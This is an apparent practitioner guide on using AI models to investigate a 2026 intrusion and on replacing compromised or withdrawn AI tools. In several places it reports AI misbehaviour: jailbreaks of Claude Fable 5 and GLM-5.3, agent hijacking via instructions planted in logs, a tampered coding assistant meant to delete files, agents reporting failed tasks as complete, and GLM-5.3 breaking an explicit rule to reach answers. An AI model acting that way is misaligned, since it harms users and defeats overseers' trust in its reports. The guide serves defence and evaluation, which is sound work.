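Approval can be quick. AppSec Santa (2026) describes an applicant whom Anthropic blocked in the morning and approved about three hours later, under an earlier version of the programme. But even the two-day target is too slow for an emergency, because the July intrusion lasted under 58 hours from the first stolen secrets. A security team should apply before it needs access.

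It should also test the access, because at most organisations approval alone doesn't give users access. An administrator has to turn Daybreak on for particular users or projects. Most of Anthropic's business customers have to assign access to a role or workspace. A good test is to send part of an old attack log through the approved account and confirm that the model reads it.

Both companies warn that approved customers will still meet refusals. OpenAI said in August that Daybreak Blue "removes those guardrails", meaning the filters around the model, but wrote in its November overview that most existing safeguards continue to apply. The November description is safer to plan with. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol but not on the newest models, such as GPT-6.2 Sol, which need Red approval.

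In OpenAI's test of advanced requests, Blue raised the completion rate only from 1.5% to 2.0%, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model for Red customers, completed 95.0% of the requests. This gap is by design, since Blue is for defensive work and the test consists mostly of offensive tasks.

A company that hires an outside firm to investigate a breach needs to ask whether the firm's AI model access covers client work. Anthropic's ordinary approval covers only an organisation's own systems, and work for clients needs a separate application, which takes about a week. OpenAI doesn't let approved customers pass Daybreak on to their own clients, and refers firms that offer such services to a partner programme.

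Some organisations can't get access at all. Daybreak isn't available in every region. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists possible reasons for exclusion, including an organisation's legal environment, the risk that someone could force it to hand over access, and military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

Schneier thinks Hugging Face's French origins probably excluded it from the special access that some US companies had, but this is uncertain. The June 2026 terms of OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* programme already covered malware analysis for approved customers, and it is not public whether Hugging Face had applied. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to the programme by 21 July, but only after discovering that its own agents were behind the intrusion, so the admission is a poor guide to how an ordinary applicant would fare.

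### Keep the evidence confidential

Trusted access may stop the refusals, but the evidence still goes to another company. An attack log can contain working credentials, customers' data, private source code and details of unpatched flaws. Both programmes normally involve storing what the customer sends.

Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 itself, which kept the attackers' data and the credentials in the log on its own systems. If Schneier is right about the blocked providers, Hugging Face had earlier tried to send its evidence to the company whose agents carried out the attack, though neither company knew at the time that those agents were responsible.

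The main cost is hardware. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) puts the model at about 753 billion parameters. The weights alone need about 753 gigabytes of memory at one byte each, or about 377 gigabytes if quantised to four bits. A smaller organisation could rent such machines, but the evidence would again leave its own systems, and the contract would have to specify who can read it.

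Running a model locally removes the provider's filters but not the refusals trained into the weights. In the tests by Campbell and colleagues, the open-weight Llama model refused 6.6% of requests, compared with 10.2% for GPT-4o and 19.5% for Claude. Wolf says an advantage of open models is that users can train them further for security work, but few teams could do that during an incident.

The analysis machine must be outside the compromised network, or the intruder may be able to read the investigation. It should have a copy of the logs, no working credentials and no internet connection. The model also shouldn't be able to run commands, because the logs contain text the attacker wrote, which may include instructions for any model that reads it.

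If a team has to use a hosted model, it can first replace each credential and customer name with its own label, used consistently so that the model can still follow one credential through the log. This protects the secrets but leaves the attack commands in place, so the provider may still block the request. Disguising the commands to get them past the filter is a bad idea, because attackers do the same and the provider may restrict the account while the team needs it.

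### The dispute over who should have capable models

Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, concluded from the refusals that defenders everywhere need more powerful models without restrictions, especially open ones, according to AsiaOne. His company's more measured incident report says the experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and advises defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own machines.

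Lukasz Olejnik, a technology consultant and visiting researcher at King's College London, told AsiaOne that restricting defenders while attackers can still get capable models puts defenders at a disadvantage. Providers worry that a model with looser restrictions would also help attackers. Wolf acknowledges that the abilities that make open models useful to defenders can also help attackers. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Baird, argues that providers should control who gets which abilities instead of applying one refusal policy to everybody.

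The value of guardrails on closed models depends largely on how far open models lag behind. If an attacker can download an equally capable open model, the guardrails obstruct defenders and deny the attacker very little. SiliconANGLE claims that GLM-5.2 matches the capabilities of Claude Fable 5, which would nearly settle the argument in Delangue's favour. AsiaOne says only that the model's programming and agent abilities nearly match those of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Any remaining gap is a reason to keep some guardrails, and the July intrusion shows what closed models can do when their developer turns the safeguards off.

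But Hugging Face's investigators needed a model that could analyse a past attack, not one that could break into systems. OpenAI's tiers suggest that a provider can allow such analysis without allowing break-ins. Kothari's position therefore fits this case best, although it does not help organisations that are outside the supported regions or have not yet passed the checks. For them, an open model may be the only one that works.

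### A worked example with 17,600 events

Models read text in small pieces called tokens, which are unrelated to access tokens. Suppose each event in the July log takes up 400 tokens. The whole log is then 17,600 × 400 = 7.04 million tokens. If each call to the model can hold up to 100,000 tokens of log, it covers 250 events, and the whole log takes 71 calls. Each call must also leave room for the instructions and the model's answer.

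It is more convenient to split the log by day first. The daily counts below come from noze.

| Day in July 2026 | Actions | Calls |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3,779 | 16 |
| 10 | 1,135 | 5 |
| 11 | 7,677 | 31 |
| 12 | 3,892 | 16 |
| 13 | 1,130 | 5 |
| Total | 17,613 | 73 |

At ten minutes a call, 73 calls would take about 12 hours one after another, or about three hours on four copies of the model. The investigators could organise the work like this:

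1. Unscramble the log as far as possible, give every event a number, and lock the original against changes.
2. Ask the model for one record per event, with fixed fields: the event number, the time, the machine, what the attacker tried, whether it worked, any credential or outside address involved, and the exact words in the log that support the answer.
3. Use an ordinary program to check that every event number has come back and that the quoted words really appear in that event. Repeat any call that fails.
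4. Let the program merge the records, sort them by time, and group them by machine and by credential.
5. Have the model summarise each call, then each day, then the whole attack. At 2,000 pieces per summary, the busiest day comes to 62,000, which fits into one call.

An intruder's sequence of actions can span two calls, so it helps to repeat the last 20 or so events of each call at the start of the next and have the program discard the duplicates. If the two calls give different results for an event, a person should read it in the log. The model may also describe the same key in different ways, so the program can match credentials by a hash of the key itself.

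Counting the events in step 3 also exposes refusals. A model that refuses only 1% of calls has about a 50% chance of refusing at least one of the 73, and each refusal would remove up to 250 events from the timeline. Campbell and colleagues warn that an automated agent may fail in this way and still report the task as complete.

The investigators then have to find out how often the model was wrong. They can compare its records of 300 randomly chosen events with the raw log. At two minutes per event, this takes ten hours, or an afternoon for three people. If they find no mistakes, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the records are wrong. If they find six, the best estimate for the whole log is about 350 mistakes, and they should look for a common cause, such as failed commands that the model counted as successful.

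A random sample says little about rare events, though. Suppose only 56 of the 17,600 events carried data out of the company. A sample of 300 would contain about one of them on average and would have a 38% chance of containing none. So a person should check every event that the model marks as a successful theft, a used credential or a change to a file. The reviewers should also draw a second sample from the events that the model labelled as failures or decoys, because any theft it missed would be among them.

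Even if a second sample of 300 contained no overlooked events, well over a hundred could remain elsewhere. The team can reduce this uncertainty with searches that don't rely on the model, such as searching the unscrambled log for every known credential, and by checking the platform's own records of outgoing traffic. A person needs to trace any statement meant for users or a regulator, such as a list of the datasets that the attackers opened, back to the raw log.

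## Decide whether a compromised or withdrawn AI tool must be replaced

Hugging Face switched models for one task because hosted models refused to process its evidence. The decision is harder when staff report that "the model is compromised", because they may mean any of five failures, and replacing the model helps with only some of them.

| Failure | Evidence that identifies it | Does changing models help? |
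|---|---|---|
| Someone stole the account or key | Requests or charges nobody can explain; logins from unfamiliar places; the key in a public file | No. Cancel the key, end open sessions and issue a new key |
| Someone tampered with the client or a plug-in | A version or file hash named in a security notice; commands or connections nobody asked for; normal answers when a clean machine calls the same model | No. Any model behind that client is still exposed |
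| An intruder breached the provider or one of its suppliers | A notice from the provider; use of a decoy credential that only the provider held | Not with data already stolen. Leaving the provider limits what a later theft can take |
| The model itself misbehaves | The fault persists with a clean client, a new key and harmless input, but disappears with another model | Usually |
| The provider or a government withdrew access | An error that names the model, and an announcement | Yes, if the same restriction doesn't cover the replacement |

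### Find the faulty part

Suppose a coding assistant starts deleting files that nobody asked it to delete. The team should first disconnect the assistant's tools and save its logs, including the full text that the model received. It can then change one thing at a time:

1. Look in the saved text for instructions that nobody on the team wrote. If the client added them, someone may have tampered with the client. If they came from a web page or document that the assistant read, the cause is prompt injection, which means hostile instructions hidden in ordinary material.
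2. Send the developer's original request to the same model from a clean machine, with a new key and no tools. If the model no longer proposes to delete anything, suspect the client or the material it read.
3. If the fault persists, send the same request to another model, and to the same model through another company that hosts it.

Models vary in how well they resist prompt injection, so switching to a new one may reduce the problem. Removing the assistant's permission to delete files is more reliable, because it prevents deletions even when an injection succeeds.

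The last test matters because a fault may come from the provider's servers. In a September 2025 postmortem, Anthropic described three infrastructure bugs that made Claude's answers worse for several weeks. One sent requests to the wrong type of server. In the worst hour, it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 on Anthropic's own service, while the peak on Amazon's cloud was 0.18%. A customer of Anthropic's service could have avoided most of that bug's effects by using the same model on Amazon's cloud.

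### Two coding tools with altered releases

In July 2025 an attacker altered Amazon Q Developer, an AI assistant that programmers add to the VS Code editor. According to Amazon's security bulletin, the attacker used an access token with excessive permissions in the project's build system to get malicious code into version 1.84.0. The code was meant to make the assistant delete the user's files and cloud resources, but a syntax error kept it from running. Amazon found no damage to customers' systems.

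Amazon released version 1.84.0 on 17 July. Many customers learned of the problem about six days later, from a press report and the bulletin. Amazon told them to remove 1.84.0 and install 1.85.0. Switching models would have left the malicious instructions in place for the new model to follow.

Cline, an open-source coding assistant, had a similar problem in February 2026. According to its security advisory, someone used a stolen publishing token to release version 2.3.0 of its command-line program on npm. The only change was an instruction to install OpenClaw, a separate AI agent that users had not asked for. The release was available for about eight hours and had roughly 4,000 downloads. Cline withdrew it, published a clean version and told users to update and to remove OpenClaw if they didn't want it.

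Cline had known about the weakness that exposed its tokens and had tried to cancel them a week earlier, but cancelled the wrong one. After replacing a key, the owner should therefore try the old one to confirm that it no longer works.

Customers of both tools could patch and keep using them, because the fault was in one identifiable version and a clean version was available. The LiteLLM compromise needed more work because that malware ran and stole credentials. Whether to patch or leave depends mostly on whether the developer can explain how the attacker got in and has fixed that weakness. A second altered release with the same cause would be a good reason to leave.

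### Two breached vendors

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Its owner, Salesloft, held tokens that let Drift read customers' records in Salesforce, a sales and support database. In August 2025 attackers stole those tokens and used them to copy data from the Salesforce accounts of more than 700 organisations, by Google's estimate.

The internet company Cloudflare published an account of its losses. The attackers copied the text of its customer support cases between 12 and 17 August, and Salesforce and Salesloft told Cloudflare on 23 August. Cloudflare searched the stolen text for secrets, found 104 of its own API tokens and replaced them all. It also disconnected Drift and removed all of Salesloft's software.

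Disconnecting made sense here because the vendor's own systems had leaked the tokens, and Cloudflare could not inspect or repair those systems. But disconnecting could not undo the copying of the support cases, so Cloudflare still had to find the secrets in them and warn its customers.

In November 2025, an attacker stole data from Mixpanel, which OpenAI had hired to measure how people used its developer website. According to OpenAI's notice, the data included names, email addresses, approximate locations and account identifiers, but no prompts, passwords or keys. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel and told users to watch for phishing. Users had no reason to replace their keys or change models, since neither was involved.

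After a vendor's breach, customers need to know which system the intruder reached and what that system held. Until the vendor can tell them, it is safer to keep using the tool only for material that would do little harm if leaked, and to replace any credential the tool holds.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and switched it off three days later. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an export control order, received at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), a US official confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the order. It took effect immediately, and because Anthropic had no reliable way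 to check users' nationality, the company cut off everyone.

The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this was routine defensive work and that every other model the company tested could produce the same demonstration, but Anthropic ran those tests itself and was defending its own product. Still, nobody claimed that Fable 5 had harmed its users or leaked their data, so customers had no security reason to distrust earlier work with it.

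Nobody outside the government could have known how long the suspension would last. Vercel, a cloud company whose gateway passes requests to many models, told its users in *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway* that it did not know "if or when" access would return. Anthropic's other models kept working, so the simplest response was to switch to one of them.

A notice from Optimizely, a marketing-software company with a similar gateway, describes a sensible way to withdraw a model. Requests for Fable 5 returned a clear error, automatic routing skipped it, and the notice named two substitutes, Claude Opus 4.8 and the much older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The notice is undated and gives a "usage-policy matter" with the provider as the reason, so it may concern a different interruption.

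The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the decision (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Customers who used Fable 5 through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited longer. A group of US organisations had already regained access to Mythos 5 after the government approved this on 26 June.

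A team that returned to Fable 5 had to test it again because the restored service behaved differently, even though the underlying model was the same. Anthropic had added a classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding and debugging work. On Anthropic's own service, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers blocked requests, and the user gets a notice. Zheng (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 access restored on AI Gateway*, advises Vercel's customers to list fallback models, which the gateway tries in order if Fable 5 refuses.

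The consultancy Gartner, in *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell*, calls the suspensions the first time a government had blocked access to a live foundation model. Whether they were the first depends on the definition, since Italy's data protection authority forced ChatGPT offline in Italy for about four weeks in 2023. Gartner thinks the immediate effect was limited because Fable 5 had been available for only three days. The same order against a model that companies had used for a year would have done much more damage.

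Moving to another American provider would not have removed the risk. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the US government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. An organisation outside the United States that can't tolerate such an interruption needs at least one fallback that it can run itself or that comes from a provider in another jurisdiction.

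### OpenAI's plan to leave Cursor

Cursor is a code editor that offers models from several companies. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it would stop supplying models to the editor on 12 November. The contract allowed OpenAI to cancel after a change of ownership, and OpenAI gave 76 days' notice, the longest the contract permitted. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms, because other companies owned by Elon Musk had broken them.

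Existing models were to keep working until the cut-off, but Cursor would get no new ones. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) sets out three options for users:

- They could connect their own OpenAI key. This worked for chat and agent requests, but not for autocomplete, background agents, automations or Cursor's command-line program, and they would pay OpenAI separately.
- They could keep the editor and install OpenAI's own coding extension, Codex.
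- They could choose another company's model inside Cursor.

The first two options kept the model and changed only how users reached it. For a team that had tuned its work to a GPT model, that was probably less disruptive than changing models. Cursor's co-founder, Michael Truell, said that OpenAI accounted for only about 5% of the editor's model traffic. Even if that figure is right, it is an average and doesn't measure the disruption to a team that used only OpenAI's models.

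The cut-off never happened. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reports that on 12 November OpenAI extended access without setting a new end date. On 2 December the companies announced a new agreement. Constantin (2026) adds in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that the editor, now called Grok Build, offers the whole GPT-6 family. Neither company has published the financial terms or explained the promised protections in detail, so customers can't judge how likely another dispute is.

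Users who moved in September did work that proved unnecessary, but those who did nothing were lucky. With 76 days' notice, a team can choose and test a replacement early, then wait to switch until the last date that leaves time to fix problems.

### The order to federal agencies

The US government's dispute with Anthropic began before Fable 5 existed. DesignRush's *Fable 5 Shutdown Exposes Every Agency's AI Blind Spot* traces it to two conditions in Anthropic's Pentagon contract that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons without human oversight. Anthropic refused to drop the conditions. At the end of February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon and some other agencies up to six months to phase them out. The Pentagon also labelled the company a "supply chain risk", which can keep its products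 out of defence contracts.

Some agencies moved within days. Reuters reported in early March that the State Department had switched its internal chatbot from Claude to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a model then almost a year old. These agencies had to switch even though there was no technical fault to repair. They could choose only the replacement and, where they had a transition period, which work to move first.

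Anthropic sued, and in late March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the order. In April, however, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the Pentagon's label in a separate case. Such rulings can change quickly, so agencies and contractors need to check which are in force before they remove Claude or start using it again.

DesignRush presents the June suspension as a consequence of the Pentagon's label but offers little support for this. Anthropic's account is more specific and points to the Amazon report. The distinction matters to private companies because the February order covered the government's own use, while the June order made two models unavailable to everyone.

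### Planned retirements

Providers also withdraw old models routinely. According to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026), OpenAI gave six months' notice for these models, and requests to them will return errors after 11 December 2026. Versions that customers have trained further will stop working the same day, so customers need to keep their own training data.

Google redirects requests for some retired models to other models. TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026) reports that from 1 December requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro go automatically to Gemini 3.8 Flash. This avoids an outage, but customers may end up using a model they haven't tested. Programs should alert someone when a different model starts answering.

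| Withdrawal | Notice | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | None | Back after about 18 days, with stricter filters |
| OpenAI models in Cursor | 76 days | Cancelled by a new agreement |
| Anthropic products in US agencies | Immediate, or up to six months | Disputed in court |
| GPT-5 and o3 | Six months | Permanent |

### Keep, restrict or switch

Three things should decide the response: the harm from continued use, the time to repair the fault, and the quality lost by switching.

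| Decision | Harm from continued use | Time to repair | Quality lost by switching | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the tool | Low once someone replaces the key or patches the client | Hours or a few days | Any loss would be unnecessary | A stolen key; Amazon Q Developer |
| Restrict it | Serious only for some data or some permissions | Unknown while the investigation continues | High | A provider's breach, until the provider knows what the intruder took |
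| Switch for one task | Confined to one kind of work | Long, or outside the customer's control | Low for that task | Repeated refusals; debugging that Fable 5's new filter blocks |
| Switch entirely | High and continuing, or access has ended | Longer than the work can wait | Acceptable after testing | Fable 5 in June; a vendor that can't explain its breach |

Restricting a tool means removing its access to secrets and private data and requiring a person to approve each command. This keeps most of the tool's benefit while the facts are uncertain, but the restriction needs an end date so that it doesn't become permanent.

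Different tasks may need different rows. Gartner advises companies to list every process that uses the affected model and rank each one by importance, autonomy, how easily someone could undo its mistakes, and how much it depends on that model. It also warns against accepting the provider's automatic substitute for everything. Some work should pause or go back to people, because a weaker model could do it badly without anyone noticing.

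When a team loses access to a model and nobody knows for how long, it can estimate how long the outage must last before switching saves money. Suppose the team loses $2,000 of work a day without its model and $500 a day with a weaker fallback, and switching costs $6,000 in testing and setup. The fallback saves $1,500 a day, so switching is worth the cost if the outage lasts more than four days.

| Response | One-day outage | 18-day outage |
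|---|---|---|
| Wait for the model to return | $2,000 | $36,000 |
| Switch at once | $6,500 | $15,000 |
| Wait four days, then switch | $2,000 | $21,000 |

The last row follows a rule from the computer science problem of whether to rent or buy skis. The team waits until the extra loss equals the cost of switching, then switches. That way, it never pays more than twice what it would have paid had it known how long the outage would last. If it has already tested a fallback and switching costs only $500, it should wait about eight hours.

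The rule only suits losses that build up steadily. A tampered client might send out a production password in its first minute, and a daily average doesn't reflect that risk. The team should disconnect such a client immediately and do the calculation afterwards.

### What EU financial rules require

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires banks, insurers and most other financial firms in the European Union to prepare for this decision. It has applied since January 2025 and covers the technology services these firms buy, which normally include hosted AI models.

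Article 28(8) requires an exit strategy for any such service that supports a "critical or important function", which is broadly one whose disruption would seriously harm the firm's finances, services or legal compliance. The requirement probably covers a model that screens payments for fraud, but not one that tidies meeting notes. The strategy must account for the provider's failure, a decline in quality, disruption of the service and the end of the contract.

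The firm must be able to leave the provider without disrupting its business, breaching its regulatory duties or harming the continuity and quality of its service to clients. It must have a comprehensive, documented exit plan, test it sufficiently and review it periodically. It must also identify alternatives and plan how to remove its data from the provider and move the service to another provider or in-house, with contingency measures to keep the business running in the meantime.

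Article 28(7) also requires contracts to let the firm terminate in certain cases, including when the provider significantly breaches the law or the contract, or has proven weaknesses in how it manages technology risk. A firm whose AI vendor suffers a security breach like Drift's may therefore have a right to end the contract early.

For critical or important functions, Article 30 also requires the contract to set an adequate transition period, during which the provider continues the service. This would have helped in a case like Cursor's, but it would have been little use on 12 June, because a provider can't lawfully continue a service that its government has ordered it to stop. A plan that relies on the transition period alone would fail in such a case, so testing should include a day when the model becomes unavailable without notice.

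## Vet the replacement model

An exit plan needs a named replacement. A candidate is suitable if it can do the task, will accept the material, can run where the data must stay, has files the team can trust, and will remain available.

Asking these questions in this order saves money. A team can try an open-weight model on harmless data through a hosting company for a few dollars. If the model does badly, the team doesn't have to buy servers for it or check hundreds of gigabytes of files.

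The candidates fall into four groups:

| | Another closed provider | Trusted-access account | Open-weight model on own machines | Open-weight model at an outside host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Includes the strongest models | The newest models may need a higher tier | Some months behind on offensive tests | The same, if the host runs the weights unaltered |
| Attack material | May refuse it | Refuses less often | Rarely refuses in published tests | Depends on any filters the host adds |
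| Where the data goes | To the provider | To the provider, which normally stores it | Nowhere | To the host |
| Files to check | Only the client software | Only the client software | Everything, including the weights | The host has to check them |
| Who can end access | The provider or a government | The same, and approval can lapse | Nobody can withdraw the copy, though laws may limit its use | The host, but the customer can take the same weights elsewhere |
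| Main cost | Fees and retesting | Fees, an application and stricter login rules | Hardware and staff | Fees and retesting |

### Can it do the task?

Hugging Face's investigators used GLM-5.2 to analyze a large attack log, but they published no error rate. Two public benchmarks measure defensive work more systematically. Both date from 2025, so their original results don't cover any model a team would consider now.

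Meta and the security firm CrowdStrike published CyberSOCEval, which tests how well models analyze malware and read threat reports. In the malware part, the model reads a record of what a malicious program did on an isolated machine, then answers multiple-choice questions about it. An answer counts only if the model picks every correct option and no wrong one. The models got roughly 15% to 28% of the malware questions right, and 43% to 53% of the threat report questions. Random guessing would have scored under 2%. Giving the models more time to reason helped less than it does in mathematics and programming.

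ExCyTIn-Bench, from a team that included Microsoft researchers, is closer to log analysis. The model gets a database with 57 tables of security logs from eight simulated attacks. It writes its own queries to answer 589 questions and earns partial credit for finding clues along the way. The best model in the original study scored 0.368 out of 1, and the average was 0.249.

These scores show that models were poor unsupervised investigators in 2025. Current models are presumably much better, but a high score on either benchmark would now be hard to interpret because the questions have been public for over a year and may be in the training data. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* describes a related problem in a test by the security company Irregular, which had GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, look for flaws that testers had added to open-source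 code. Code memorized during training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, though in some of them it only supported a finding the model had already made.

A log from one of the organisation's own past incidents avoids most of this problem, provided nobody has published it.

### What offensive scores can add

Much of the published testing of current models measures how well they carry out attacks, and those scores are a weak guide to defensive work. An attack can succeed if one of many attempts gets through, whereas a model reading a log has to be right about thousands of events and must not invent any. The skills overlap somewhat, since reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code) is useful for both writing exploits and analysing malware.

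The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, estimated in July 2026 that leading open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks. The estimate, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, rests on two kinds of test:

- **Short tasks.** Models had five attempts at each of 70 tasks in areas such as reverse engineering, cryptography and finding software flaws. GLM-5.2, from June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, from February.
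- **Simulated networks.** In the main example, a model had to complete a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. It considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind. The networks also had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty for the models.

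AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from these results. The estimate is still a reason to shortlist an open model, particularly if the organisation's usual model is more than seven months older than the open one. The comparison does not extend to the strongest closed models of April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which made some of the largest jumps AISI has seen. AISI did not predict whether open models would match them.

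GLM-5.2 soon lost its lead among open models. A joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 did better on offensive tasks but remained well behind the leading US models, according to The Decoder. Z.ai then released GLM-5.3 in August.

### Three evaluations of GLM-5.3

On 17 September, CAISI, part of the US government's standards institute NIST, called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. It combined its cyber benchmarks into one estimate, which put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the leading US models. Some of those US models were open only to vetted users (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*), so the gap between GLM-5.3 and the models an ordinary customer could buy was probably smaller.

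CAISI's work has a political purpose as well as a technical one. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study* explains that CAISI's tests of Chinese models serve a White House plan that also aims to gauge global competition. When CAISI published its DeepSeek results in 2025, the US commerce secretary called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI's criticism of Chinese models therefore deserves careful scrutiny, but its estimate of GLM-5.3's ability is close to what the British institute found for GLM-5.2.

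Anthropic published its own tests twelve days later. On ExploitBench, which uses known flaws in the part of Google Chrome that runs JavaScript, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports that on an internal benchmark of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4%, against 6% for Mythos. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance, particularly the one on ExploitBench, which has only 41 flaws, so the 410 attempts were presumably ten at each.

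Anthropic's capability results deserve some trust because they broadly agree with CAISI's, even though Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, was considering a stock market listing, and argues for government testing of such models. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, also report getting past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, and anyone who has the weights can remove most of the refusals.

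Irregular's evaluation is the most useful of the three for a defender, because it also examined whether the model obeyed instructions. The company tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks with several dependent stages. The model completed three at least once, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment, although the tests were not identical.

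In another set of tests, Irregular explicitly forbade GLM-5.3 to output code from memory, but the model repeatedly did so, word for word, and reached correct answers that way. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting the expected result by breaking a rule that the result was supposed to depend on. Neither news account reports how often this happened or how a closed model behaved under the same ban, so it is unclear whether GLM-5.3 is worse than its rivals. Irregular sells AI security and benefits from alarming findings, but whether a model broke an explicit rule is fairly objective.

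An investigator may tell a model to use only what is in the log, to leave the original files alone, or to mark which events are uncertain. A model that ignores such rules can still produce a convincing timeline. Irregular advises organisations to test how reliably a model follows restrictions before they give it more access. It is safer still to enforce the important restrictions outside the model, for example by giving its account read-only access to the evidence.

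### Will it accept the material?

The open-weight models in these tests rarely refused. GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's offensive tasks, and Kimi K3 helped with exploit development without objection. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's short tasks, mainly in reverse engineering, but accepted them after a few retries. A model that helps with attacks will probably also agree to read attack logs. But malware analysis relies on reverse engineering, so a team using V4-Pro should expect some refusals and have its software retry the refused requests.

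The answer can also depend on who runs the model. Baptista and Chen, reporting for Reuters, write that Z.ai planned to offer GLM-5.3's most sensitive security functions only to verified users, through its own trusted-access programme. A request that works with the downloaded weights may therefore fail on Z.ai's service, and another hosting company may use different filters. The team should test each candidate through the service and account it would use in an emergency.

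A customer of a closed provider, with or without trusted access, can vet a model only by sending it realistic material and checking the results. One successful test isn't enough, because a provider can tighten its filters without changing the model's name, as Anthropic did when Claude Fable 5 returned.

A model can also follow instructions that an attacker has left in the log, which CAISI calls agent hijacking. In CAISI's 2025 tests, DeepSeek's R1 model tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of hijacking attempts, compared with 4% for US models. CAISI (2026) describes GLM-5.2 as potentially more resistant to hijacking than the other Chinese open-weight models it tested, but this doesn't show that GLM-5.2 is as resistant as a leading closed model.

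### Can it run where the data must stay?

A model has to fit into the memory of the machine's graphics processors to run at a useful speed. The memory for the weights, in bytes, is the number of parameters times the bits per parameter, divided by eight. A model with 700 billion parameters therefore needs 700 GB at 8 bits and 350 GB at 4 bits.

GLM-5.2 has about 753 billion parameters, which Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* rounds to 750 billion. According to SemiAnalysis, GLM-5.3 uses the same base model, so it needs about as much memory. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai's smaller GLM-5.3 Flash has 320 billion parameters.

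| Model | Parameters | Weights at 8 bits | Weights at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round example | 700 billion | 700 GB | 350 GB |
| GLM-5.2 | 753 billion | 753 GB | 377 GB |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 320 billion | 320 GB | 160 GB |

The real figures are somewhat higher because quantised files also store the scales that turn the rounded numbers back into approximate weights. A "4-bit" file often uses 4.5 to 5 bits per parameter, which comes to between 424 and 471 GB for GLM-5.2.

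The model also needs working memory for the text it is processing. If this takes 100 kilobytes per token, for example, a call with 100,000 tokens of log needs 10 GB, and four simultaneous calls need 40 GB. The calls can share one copy of the weights, so running four at once does not require four times the hardware. Memory use per token varies a lot between models, so the team should measure it with the longest text it expects to use.

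A common type of server has eight graphics processors. If each has 80 GB of memory, the server has 640 GB, which is enough for GLM-5.2 at 4 bits per weight but not at 8. If each has 141 GB, the server has 1,128 GB, which leaves about 375 GB free at 8 bits. Large models often use only some of their weights for each token, which makes them faster but does not reduce the memory they need.

Such a server typically costs several hundred thousand dollars, while hosted models are cheap to use. AISI estimates that 100 million tokens of its network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' own prices. At those rates, the seven million tokens of a log like Hugging Face's would cost about $6 or less. The actual price depends on how much text the model generates and how often it reprocesses the same text, but even ten times as much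 would be only about $60. The reasons to buy hardware are therefore confidentiality and control, and an organisation that rarely handles material it can't send out may not need any.

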